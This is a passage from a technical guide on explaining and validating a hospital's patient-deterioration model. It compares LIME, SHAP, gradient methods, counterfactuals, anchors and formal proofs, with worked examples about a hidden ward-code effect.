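To check accuracy, the hospital can train an opaque model on the same data. The ICO describes banks and insurers doing this with "challenger" models. The hospital should compare the two models at the same number of alarms. If the opaque model catches 82 of every 100 deteriorating patients and the readable one catches 80, the hospital has to weigh the two extra patients caught against the risk that the opaque model has a hidden fault that silences alarms on a whole ward. The ward code model is a strong candidate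 for the readable option, because its inputs are mostly familiar measurements and its suspected fault would be visible in a chart.

The hospital cannot choose a readable model if it buys a finished opaque model or needs a system that writes text. For images, it also cannot do so if experts cannot agree on a list of concepts or label enough examples. Even when the data form a suitable table, every readable candidate may miss too many patients. In any of these cases, the hospital has to explain an opaque model after training, most often with attribution methods.

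## Attribution methods that score each input

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to one output. It might report that lactate added 24 points to a patient's score and the ward code added 17. Validation teams like such reports because they cover every input, including those nobody suspected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. The table lists four of the best known.

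| Method | Access it needs | Models it works on | Settings that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Any | How it alters the input, how close a copy must be to count, how many inputs it reports |
| SHAP | Outputs only, or the decision trees themselves for the fast exact version | Any | Reference data, treatment of correlated inputs, number of subsets tried |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Neural networks | Baseline, path, number of steps |
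| Grad-CAM | Gradients and the values inside one layer | Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images | The layer, and the output to be explained |

If the hospital buys a closed model, it can use only LIME and the slower versions of SHAP.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, approximates the model with a simple weighted sum that only has to be right near one case. For a patient's record, it works as follows:

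1. Make several thousand altered copies of the record, for instance by adding random noise to each value. (For text, LIME deletes words, and for images it greys out patches.)
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than *K* inputs.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

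Step 4 looks for the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

Here *f* is the hospital's model, *x* is the patient, *z* is an altered copy of *x*, and *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*. The kernel width *σ* determines what counts as near. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.

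The kernel width can determine whether LIME finds an effect. Suppose the model adds 20 points when lactate is above 4, and the patient's lactate is 4.5. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to copies with lactate between 4.3 and 4.7, which all get the 20 points, so LIME estimates that lactate has no effect. A wider kernel also gives weight to copies below 4, which don't get the 20 points, so LIME estimates a strong effect. Each estimate is correct for the neighbourhood its kernel covers.

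Ribeiro and colleagues show how LIME can expose a fault that accuracy tests miss. A model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism was right on 94 per cent of test posts. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so relying on these words did not lower the model's test accuracy.

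A low *K* can still leave out the ward code, just as a short display can. The linear model may also fit badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. The repeated runs in the explanation record would reveal some of this uncertainty.

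### SHAP and a worked example

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus one term for each input. They then set three requirements. The explanation must add up to the model's output, a missing input's term must be zero, and an input's term must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, meet all three requirements.

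The Shapley value of input *i* is:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every subset *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, and *n* is the total number of inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the program keeps the patient's own values for the inputs in *S* and fills in the rest from reference patients.

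Suppose a small version of the hospital's model uses only lactate, heart rate and ward code, and gives a patient on a busy ward a score of 60.

| Inputs known | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Lactate | 30 |
| Heart rate | 16 |
| Ward | 25 |
| Lactate and heart rate | 40 |
| Lactate and ward | 45 |
| Heart rate and ward | 31 |
| All three | 60 |

The formula gives the same result as revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much each one changes the average score, and averaging each input's changes over all possible orders.

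| Order of revealing | Lactate | Heart rate | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate, ward | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Lactate, ward, heart rate | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Heart rate, lactate, ward | 24 | 6 | 20 |
| Heart rate, ward, lactate | 29 | 6 | 15 |
| Ward, lactate, heart rate | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Ward, heart rate, lactate | 29 | 6 | 15 |
| **Average** | **23.7** | **9.7** | **16.7** |

Apart from rounding, the averages sum to 50, the difference between the patient's 60 and the starting value of 10.

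### What the ward's 16.7 points mean

The validators can conclude that the model uses the ward code only if the program filled in unknown values without regard to the known ones, as the "interventional" version of SHAP does. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an input the model does not use always scores zero in this version but may not in the alternative.

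If the program replaces only the ward and keeps the patient's lactate and heart rate, the average score falls from 60 to 40. This drop of 20 points is larger than the ward's Shapley value of 16.7 because the Shapley value also averages in the orders in which the ward came earlier and added only 15. Both figures are averages over the reference patients' wards, so the validators cannot use either to predict the effect of moving the patient to a particular ward. The patient might score 35 on one ward and 55 on another, where the alarm would still sound. The validators need a swap test to find the score on a given ward. The Shapley value also does not show whether the ward makes patients sicker, or how much the ward code matters for other patients.

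An input that scores zero may still have affected the prediction. Suppose the ward raises the average score by 12 points when neither of the other two inputs is known, lowers it by 12 when both are known, and otherwise has no effect. Its Shapley value is then zero, even though the ward lowers the patient's final score by 12 points. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this kind of cancellation, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models in which the input that decides the prediction scores zero.

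SHAP can still find an effect that a simple swap test misses. Suppose the model adds 15 points if either the ward code or the bed type indicates the respiratory ward. Changing only the code has no effect on a respiratory patient's score, because the bed type still indicates that ward. If the reference patients come from other wards, SHAP also evaluates the cases in which both inputs are unknown, and assigns 7.5 points to each input. The hospital wrote its explanation requirement to catch hidden ward effects like this.

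### What SHAP costs

An exact calculation needs the average score for every subset of the inputs, and *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Three inputs have 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and the hospital's full set of 100 has more than 10³⁰. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that works for every model.

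Sampling versions try only some of the subsets. The best known is Kernel SHAP, in which Lundberg and Lee fit a linear model as LIME does, but choose the weights so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. A subset with *s* known inputs gets this weight, where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size:

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

With 20 inputs, a subset with one known input counts about 49,000 times as much as a subset with ten, because it shows the effect of a single input more clearly.

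Suppose the sampling version tries 2,088 subsets of a model's 20 inputs and fills in the unknown values from 100 reference patients. Each explanation then takes 2,088 × 100 = 208,800 model calls. The 299 randomly sampled cases the hospital planned to review would take 62 million calls, or about 17 hours at one millisecond a call. Explaining 3,000 patients near the alarm threshold would take about a week. A graphics processor can shorten this by running many model calls at once. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained 9,000 cases from a credit dataset in about 24 hours, using 1,024 subsets and 100 reference rows for each case.

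A swap test takes far less computation than SHAP, which is another reason to try it first. Trying 40 wards for each of the 299 patients takes about 12,000 calls, or 12 seconds.

Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of calls. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds combinations of inputs to Kernel SHAP's linear model and reports more accurate estimates. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that the most effective estimators usually fit a simpler stand-in model and calculate its Shapley values exactly. If the stand-in cannot reproduce the original model, some of these estimates stay wrong however many calls the team makes. Kernel SHAP and PolySHAP estimates do approach the true values as the methods try more subsets.

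#### The fast exact method for trees

For models made of decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, which keeps track of how many subsets reach each leaf instead of running the model on every subset. Its running time grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves on a tree and *D* the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that product is 800,000, however many inputs the model has. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) speeds up the calculation further.

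Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that precise sampling for one kidney disease dataset would have taken almost two days of processor time. Their tree method, TreeSHAP, was several orders of magnitude faster on models of moderate size and gave identical answers on repeated runs. A hospital whose model uses boosted trees, as the real eCARTv5 does, should therefore prefer TreeSHAP to a sampling version. The hospital needs a copy of the trees to run it.

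"Exact" here means free of sampling error. TreeSHAP still has to fill in unknown inputs, and Lundberg and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The default uses the proportions of training cases that went down each branch, and the alternative treats the inputs as independent. The explanation record should state which one the team used.

### How the reference data change the answer

In the worked example, the reference patients came from the whole hospital. If they had all come from the patient's own ward but were otherwise like everyone else, the starting value would be 25, because the ward would in effect always be known.

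| Reference patients | Starting value | Lactate | Heart rate | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital | 10 | 23.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| Patient's own ward | 25 | 24.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 60 and contain no calculation error. The hospital-wide comparison shows why this patient scores higher than patients in general, and the ward comparison shows why the patient scores higher than others on the same ward. A validator looking for a ward effect needs the hospital-wide comparison.

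A small reference sample adds random variation to the explanations. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly explained the same predictions with different samples of 100 reference rows. In their example of a refused loan, the three most important inputs in one run were entirely different from those in another, although the model and the applicant were the same. Some of the variation may have come from the random choice of subsets, which the software did not let them fix. Explanations of confident predictions were also unstable.

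Hwang and colleagues also replaced the reference rows with a few cluster averages. The runs then agreed more closely, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. The hospital should therefore compare its chosen sample with a much larger one on a few dozen cases before it explains thousands.

According to *RelShap* (2026), taking the reference rows from the training data rather than the full dataset makes little difference if the two have similar distributions. But a heavily skewed reference set can badly distort the explanation. The explanation also depends on how engineers encode an input. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), dividing age into more bands made it the most important input for many more people. A supplier who groups 40 wards into two blocks, medical and surgical, could similarly make the ward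 look less important.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, users of SHAP have to choose between two versions of it. Suppose half the hospital's patients have high lactate, and exactly those patients are on the respiratory ward. The model does not use the ward. It scores patients 40 if their lactate is high and 0 otherwise, so the average score is 20.

| Version | How it fills in unknown values | Lactate | Ward |
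|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | From any reference patient | 20 | 0 |
| Conditional | From reference patients who match the known values | 10 | 10 |

The conditional version gives the ward 10 points because anyone who knows the ward can work out the lactate. That describes the data correctly, but it would lead a validator to think the model uses the ward when it doesn't. Sarpong and Commey say the two versions give the same scores only when the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version and then suggest assuming independence to simplify the calculation, so two programs called SHAP may calculate different things.

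To find out whether the model reads the ward code, the hospital should use the interventional version. But like the swap test, it runs the model on some combinations of inputs that never occur. *RelShap* is designed to reduce this problem by filling in values that fit relationships found in the data.

Neither version reliably ranks inputs that carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports experiments in which the order of two correlated inputs with equal effects flipped nearly half the time, and switching versions did not help. The experiments used one software package's approximation, so they are better evidence about that package than about the theory. A team can avoid the problem by treating the ward code, bed type and observation times as a single input with one score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this by proving that group scores can represent some simple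 functions of correlated inputs that individual scores cannot.

### Gradient methods for neural networks

Neural networks allow faster methods, because engineers can calculate the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input, in one pass. But the gradient at the patient's own values can mislead. Suppose a network adds 10 points for each unit of lactate up to 4 and nothing beyond that. For a patient with a lactate of 5, the gradient for lactate is zero, although lactate added 40 points to the score.

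Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the patient *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

With a baseline lactate of 1, the path runs from 1 to 5. The slope is 10 for the first three quarters of the path and zero for the rest, so it averages 7.5. Multiplying by the difference of 4 gives 30 points, which equals the score's rise between 1 and 5. With a baseline of 4.5, lactate would get zero points because the slope is zero from 4.5 to 5.

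A program approximates the integral by adding up the gradient at points along the path. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5 per cent of the true value. At 100 points a case and three milliseconds a point, 299 cases take about a minute and a half. The paper also describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

Integrated gradients cannot explain the hospital's tree model, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Even in a neural network, the method suits the ward code badly, because no value lies halfway between orthopaedics and respiratory medicine. The method's inventors claimed that it was the only one to satisfy certain reasonable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn,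 2023) has since proved uniqueness for four revised sets of properties, but these results don't determine which baseline a hospital should use.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method for networks that process images. The last convolutional layer of such a network contains a set of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM works in three steps:

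1. Calculate how much the output *y* would change with each cell of each feature map *A*ᵏ.
2. Average these gradients over the *Z* cells of each map to get its weight: *w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted maps, set negative values to zero, and lay the result over the image as a heat map: max(0, Σ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ).

If the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the feature maps are 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. For the chest X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", a heat map could therefore show that the corner of the image mattered, but perhaps not that the word did. Step 3 discards negative values, so the map also omits anything that lowered the output. If a marker in the corner made the network less likely to predict illness, the corner would stay dark.

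A shorter *Grad-CAM* paper (2016) reports that a sharper variant of the method helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions. This is encouraging, but the participants compared two networks, and a validator usually has only one.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the strongest theoretical result against SHAP and integrated gradients. The result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including these two. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect.

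We can see the problem in a model whose only input is lactate. Suppose the patient's lactate is 3, half the reference patients have a lactate of 1, and the other half have 5. Because there is only one input, the SHAP score is the model's output for the patient minus its average output for the reference patients.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at lactate 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Close to lactate 3 | Flat | Rises 10 points per unit |
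| Scores at lactate 1 and 5 | 20 and 20 | 30 and 50 |
| SHAP score for lactate | 40 − 20 = 20 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Lactate has a SHAP score of 20 in Model A and 0 in Model B, but a small change in lactate near 3 has no effect on Model A's output and a clear effect on Model B's. The validator wanted to know about this effect, but the SHAP score depends on the model's output at lactate values of 1 and 5.

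Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the patient. They assume that the input can take a range of values, that some reference patients lie outside the range the validator is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough for its output curve to bend almost anywhere, as ordinary neural networks are. If a rule based only on the attribution has at least a 90 per cent chance of flagging any model in which the input matters locally, it can guarantee at most a 10 per cent chance of clearing a model in which the input doesn't matter locally, which is no better than flagging models at random 90 per cent of the time.

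Three common inferences from attribution scores are therefore invalid. A positive score doesn't show that raising the input would raise the output, a zero score doesn't show that the model ignores the input, and a large score doesn't show that the output is sensitive to small changes in the input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

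Some inferences from attributions are still valid. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. A non-zero interventional SHAP score still shows that the model uses the input somewhere, though perhaps not near this patient. Running the model many times can also show whether it is sensitive to an input. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of models that are sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. That is a tenth of the calls in the SHAP example above. The calculation assumes that the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

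The theorem covers questions about lactate or heart rate, such as whether a slightly higher value would have set off the alarm. To answer those, the validators should change the value and run the model. The theorem doesn't directly cover whether the model uses the ward code at all, because that question is about every possible ward and no reference patient can lie outside that range.

### When the supplier runs the explainer

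The errors described so far are accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also deliberately build a model to look harmless. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, many of which don't resemble real ones. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these records and behaves well only on them, while still treating real people badly.

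Slack and colleagues started with models that decided purely on race or gender, then disguised them. The disguise removed that attribute from first place in LIME's explanations for 91 to 100 per cent of people. It was less effective against SHAP, where it removed the attribute from first place for 67 to 100 per cent. The models disguised against SHAP also agreed with the originals on only 75 to 91 per cent of held-out cases.

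*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanation methods leave so much room for choice that a supplier doesn't need to tamper with the model to produce explanations nobody can contest. In the worked example, drawing the reference patients from one ward reduced the ward's score from 16.7 to zero. A supplier could defend that choice as a comparison between similar patients.

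The hospital should therefore run the explainer itself, or have an independent laboratory do it, and select the reference patients after the supplier has delivered the final model. It should also test the model on unaltered records, because a disguised model still produces faulty scores on those. For example, the team could compare the scores of pairs of real patients who have similar blood values but are on different wards. If the scores differ by 15 points and SHAP gives the ward code an attribution near zero, the team should find out why before it accepts either result.

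## Counterfactuals, rules and proofs about single decisions

Attribution methods divide a prediction among the inputs, but they do not show what would have reversed the decision. Three other kinds of explanation do, and each suits a different validation question:

- A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. It suits the question "What would have stopped this alarm?"
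- A rule states conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. It suits the question "Which other patients would set off the alarm in the same way?"
- A proof identifies inputs that fix the decision whatever the others are. It suits the question "Could anything else in the record have stopped this alarm?"

### Counterfactuals

Suppose a patient has just moved from intensive care to a general ward, but the record still contains the intensive care code. The patient scores 60, above the threshold of 50, so the alarm sounds. When the validators change only the ward code to general, the score falls to 35, which is too low to trigger the alarm. That change is a counterfactual explanation of the alarm.

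Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Their method searches for the altered input *x*′ that solves:

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

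Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original input, *y*′ is the output the team wants, and *d* is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The first term penalises outputs far from *y*′, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The program raises *λ* in steps until the output is close enough to *y*′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is how far a typical patient is from the median. This method tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs. However, ward codes are labels and have no median, so the hospital must decide how far apart two wards are. Suppose it counts any change of ward as a distance of 1. Any score below 50 would stop the alarm, so the hospital can compare the candidates by distance alone.

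| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ward code from intensive care to general | 35 | 1 |
| Lactate from 4.0 to 2.2 (MAD 0.6) | 49 | 3 |
| Lactate from 4.0 to 3.1, and heart rate from 120 to 96 (MAD 12) | 49 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |

The search would return the ward change. If the hospital had counted a change of ward as a distance of 4, the search would have returned the lactate change instead, and the validators would have seen nothing wrong. A team looking for ward effects should therefore run a separate search that can change only the ward code and other administrative inputs.

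All three rows are valid counterfactuals for the same alarm, because there are usually many ways to cross a threshold. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and suggest that a varied set of counterfactuals can be more useful than the closest one. They also show how much the result depends on the distance measure. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what would have given one above-average student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual lowered the student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and the exam score from 48 to 45.9. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell to 32.4.

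The search produces impossible people, such as a student with a grade average of −1.6, because it treats the inputs as independent and does not account for which values can occur. In the same experiment, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues therefore fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closest result. In a second experiment, on diabetes, they also kept every input within the range of the training data. Such limits still allow impossible combinations, such as a systolic blood pressure of 90 with a diastolic pressure of 100, when systolic is by definition the higher. Images are harder, because the closest altered image often seems to lie just outside the range of real ones. Wachter and colleagues call for more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

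The change from 60 to 35 is firm evidence that the model depends on the ward code, because the two records differ in nothing else and the comparison involves no reference data or estimation. But it concerns only one patient, and the same change might stop the alarm for 3 patients in the test data or for 300. A counterfactual that leaves the ward code unchanged also doesn't show that the model ignores the code. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students, although the same network had scored them all. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to find systematic bias. The hospital should therefore repeat the ward change on all its test patients before deciding how serious the fault is.

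### Rules that hold in most cases

In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also introduced LIME, proposed explaining a decision with an if-then rule, called an anchor. An anchor for the patient above might be "if the ward code is intensive care and lactate is above 2, the alarm sounds". The method uses altered records to calculate a rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the records meeting the rule's conditions that receive the same decision as the patient. Coverage is the share of all the altered records that meet the conditions. If 30 of every 1,000 altered records meet both conditions, and the alarm sounds for 97 per cent of those, the rule has a precision of 97 per cent and a coverage of 3 per cent.

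The search builds a rule one condition at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every record.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one condition that is true of the patient, such as "lactate is above 2".
3. Test each candidate on altered records. For tabular data, these keep the values in the rule and take the rest of the row from the validation data.
4. Draw more records for the candidates whose ranking is still uncertain, then keep the best ten.
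5. Add another condition to each and repeat. Of the rules that reach 95 per cent precision, return the one with the highest coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues' search took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. It can expose a fault in the model by returning a condition that should not affect the prediction. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one rule the search returned for re-arrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

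A rule that leaves out the ward code is much weaker evidence. Suppose the model never raises an alarm for one quiet ward, which accounts for 4 per cent of the sampled records. The rule "if lactate is above 4, the alarm sounds" could still be right 96 per cent of the time and pass the test. The team should save the records that broke the rule and group them by ward to see whether they have something in common. The rule's precision also applies only to records like those in the sample, so it may fall after the hospital renumbers its wards. Because the search estimates precision from a sample, it allows a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is below the threshold.

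Coverage is often low. Across three tabular datasets and three types of model, the average rule applied to between 1 and 29 per cent of unseen cases. Predictions near a decision boundary need especially long rules. In one example, a model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, and the rule needed nine conditions. The hospital requires explanations for scores from 35 to 65, where long rules are most likely. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to divide continuous inputs into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The 4 in "lactate is above 4" may therefore be the edge of a band rather than a point where the model's behaviour changes.

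Rules help people recognise when an explanation applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's decisions on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". After seeing one rule, the students were right in 93 to 100 per cent of the cases they chose to judge, depending on the task. After seeing one LIME explanation, they were right in 58 to 98 per cent, though they attempted about twice as many cases. The study did not test whether rules help people find faults.

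### Proofs that cover every permitted change

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it over the full range of each input, so the guarantee covers every possible record that shares those values. "Minimal" means that removing any input from the set would break the guarantee.

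Suppose a small model adds up points for four inputs, each of which can contribute as little as zero. The patient with the intensive care code gets 2 points for temperature, 6 for heart rate, 27 for lactate and 25 for the ward code, for a total of 60. The team lets one input at a time take any value and works out the lowest score that could result.

| Inputs released | Lowest possible score | Conclusion |
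|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 58 | Leave temperature out |
| Temperature and heart rate | 52 | Leave heart rate out |
| Temperature, heart rate and lactate | 25 | Keep lactate |
| Temperature, heart rate and ward code | 27 | Keep the ward code |

The explanation consists of the lactate value and the ward code. As long as those two stay the same, the alarm will sound at any temperature and heart rate. Every abductive explanation of this alarm must include the ward code, because changing the code alone would stop the alarm.

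In a neural network, simple addition does not give the lowest score. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) instead uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. Each neuron in the paper's networks outputs either zero or a weighted sum, whichever is larger, and a yes-or-no variable represents that choice. The method releases each input in turn, and the solver looks for values of the released inputs that would change the decision. If none exist, the input stays released. Otherwise it goes into the explanation. This takes one solver call per input, but a single call can take a very long time, because each additional neuron can double the number of cases to consider.

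Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with only 10 to 20 neurons in one hidden layer. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 inputs, an explanation took 0.06 seconds and contained 11 inputs on average. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, an explanation took about 53 seconds. A case can have several minimal explanations of different sizes, and finding the smallest is much harder than finding any one of them. For the digits, they could not find a smallest explanation within an hour.

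#### VeriX and its successors

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, made larger networks manageable partly by limiting how far the released inputs can move. If *A* is the explanation and *B* is all the other inputs, VeriX guarantees that:

if ‖*x*_B − *x*′_B‖ ≤ *ε*, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *δ*

The bound *ε* is the largest permitted change to the released inputs, and *δ* is the largest acceptable change in the output. For a classification, *δ* is zero. For a score, the hospital could set *δ* to the 5 points its clinicians tolerate, and the proof would then cover the score as well as the alarm.

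VeriX first tries to release the inputs that affect the output least. On handwritten digits, this order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. For each input kept in the explanation, the solver also returns the altered case that changed the decision, which gives the team a counterfactual.

Wu and colleagues also tested explanations from Anchors by combining them with other images. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations held in all 1,000 attempts. This is a harsh test for a method that allows exceptions, because a rule with exactly 95 per cent precision would hold throughout even 100 random attempts only 0.6 per cent of the time.

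Later methods are faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations than VeriX and computes them faster. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on how much a whole group of inputs could change the output, so it can release many inputs at once. The table gives average results from different computers and with different values of *ε*, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

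| Method | Network | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Small, for handwritten digits | 181 | 3 minutes |
| VeriX | Convolutional, for traffic signs | 357 | 14 minutes |
| VeriX with a faster, less exact check | About 106,000 neurons, for traffic signs | Larger than necessary | 2.4 hours |
| VeriX+ | Convolutional, for traffic signs | 338 | 185 seconds |
| FAME | The same network as for VeriX+ | 322 | 7 seconds |

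Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions by ResNet-2B, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by working on a simplified network and restoring detail where necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses results from earlier solver calls. Its experiments cover only networks with the same kind of neuron that Ignatiev and colleagues used, because such networks are easier to verify in practice. All these experiments used image classifiers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier solver methods for random forests and boosted trees, which are relevant to a hospital with a tree model.

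If one of the faster checks cannot determine whether an input matters, the method keeps that input in the explanation, so the ward code might appear even though the model ignores it. If the code does not appear, the proof is still valid, and no permitted change to the code alone could have reversed the decision.

### Comparing the three

| | Counterfactual | Anchor | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
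| Guarantee | Certain for the one change found | Holds in about 95% or more of sampled cases | Holds for every permitted change |
| Size | Often one or two inputs | From one condition to nine or more | Often more than half the inputs in a table |
| Cost | Low: one model run for each ward tried, or a short search | Seconds to minutes | Under a second for tiny networks, minutes or hours for larger ones |
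| Repeatability | Depends on the distance measure and starting points | Depends on the random sample | Repeatable with the same order of inputs, unless a check runs out of time |
| Access | Outputs, though Wachter's search also uses gradients | Outputs only | The whole model |

A hospital that buys a closed model can therefore use anchors and simple counterfactuals, but not proofs.

Proofs can also be too long to read, and they may cover only tiny changes. Across the tables that Ignatiev and colleagues tested, the average explanation contained 60.5 per cent of the inputs, which would be about 60 of the hospital's 100. With images, a larger *ε* makes the explanation longer, while a very small one can leave it empty. For one handwritten zero, Wu and colleagues found that no change of up to 1 per cent could alter the prediction, so every pixel was irrelevant.

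The hospital can avoid both problems when it already suspects certain inputs. Instead of computing a full explanation, it can fix the clinical inputs, let all the administrative inputs vary over their full range, and use the solver to check whether the alarm could stop. If it could not, the team has ruled out the ward fault for that patient without reading a list. The administrative inputs must all be free to vary at the same time because, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, two inputs that are irrelevant separately can be decisive together, like the ward code and bed type in the SHAP example.

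The team doesn't need the solver for the ward code alone, since it can try all 40 wards. Trying every combination of several inputs soon takes too long, however. Forty wards, 10 bed types and 1,440 possible values for the minutes between observations make 576,000 combinations, which take about ten minutes per patient if each model run takes a millisecond. One more input with 50 values raises that to about eight hours. A solver is then worth trying, although it may return impossible patients unless the team adds constraints, such as which bed types each ward has.

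The limit on the size of changes is harder to avoid with images. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, allowing each pixel to change by up to 5 per cent. This covers modest changes in brightness but not replacing the mown grass beside a runway with sand, so a proof of this kind could not rule out that the runway network relies on the grass.

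## Explanations drawn from many decisions at once

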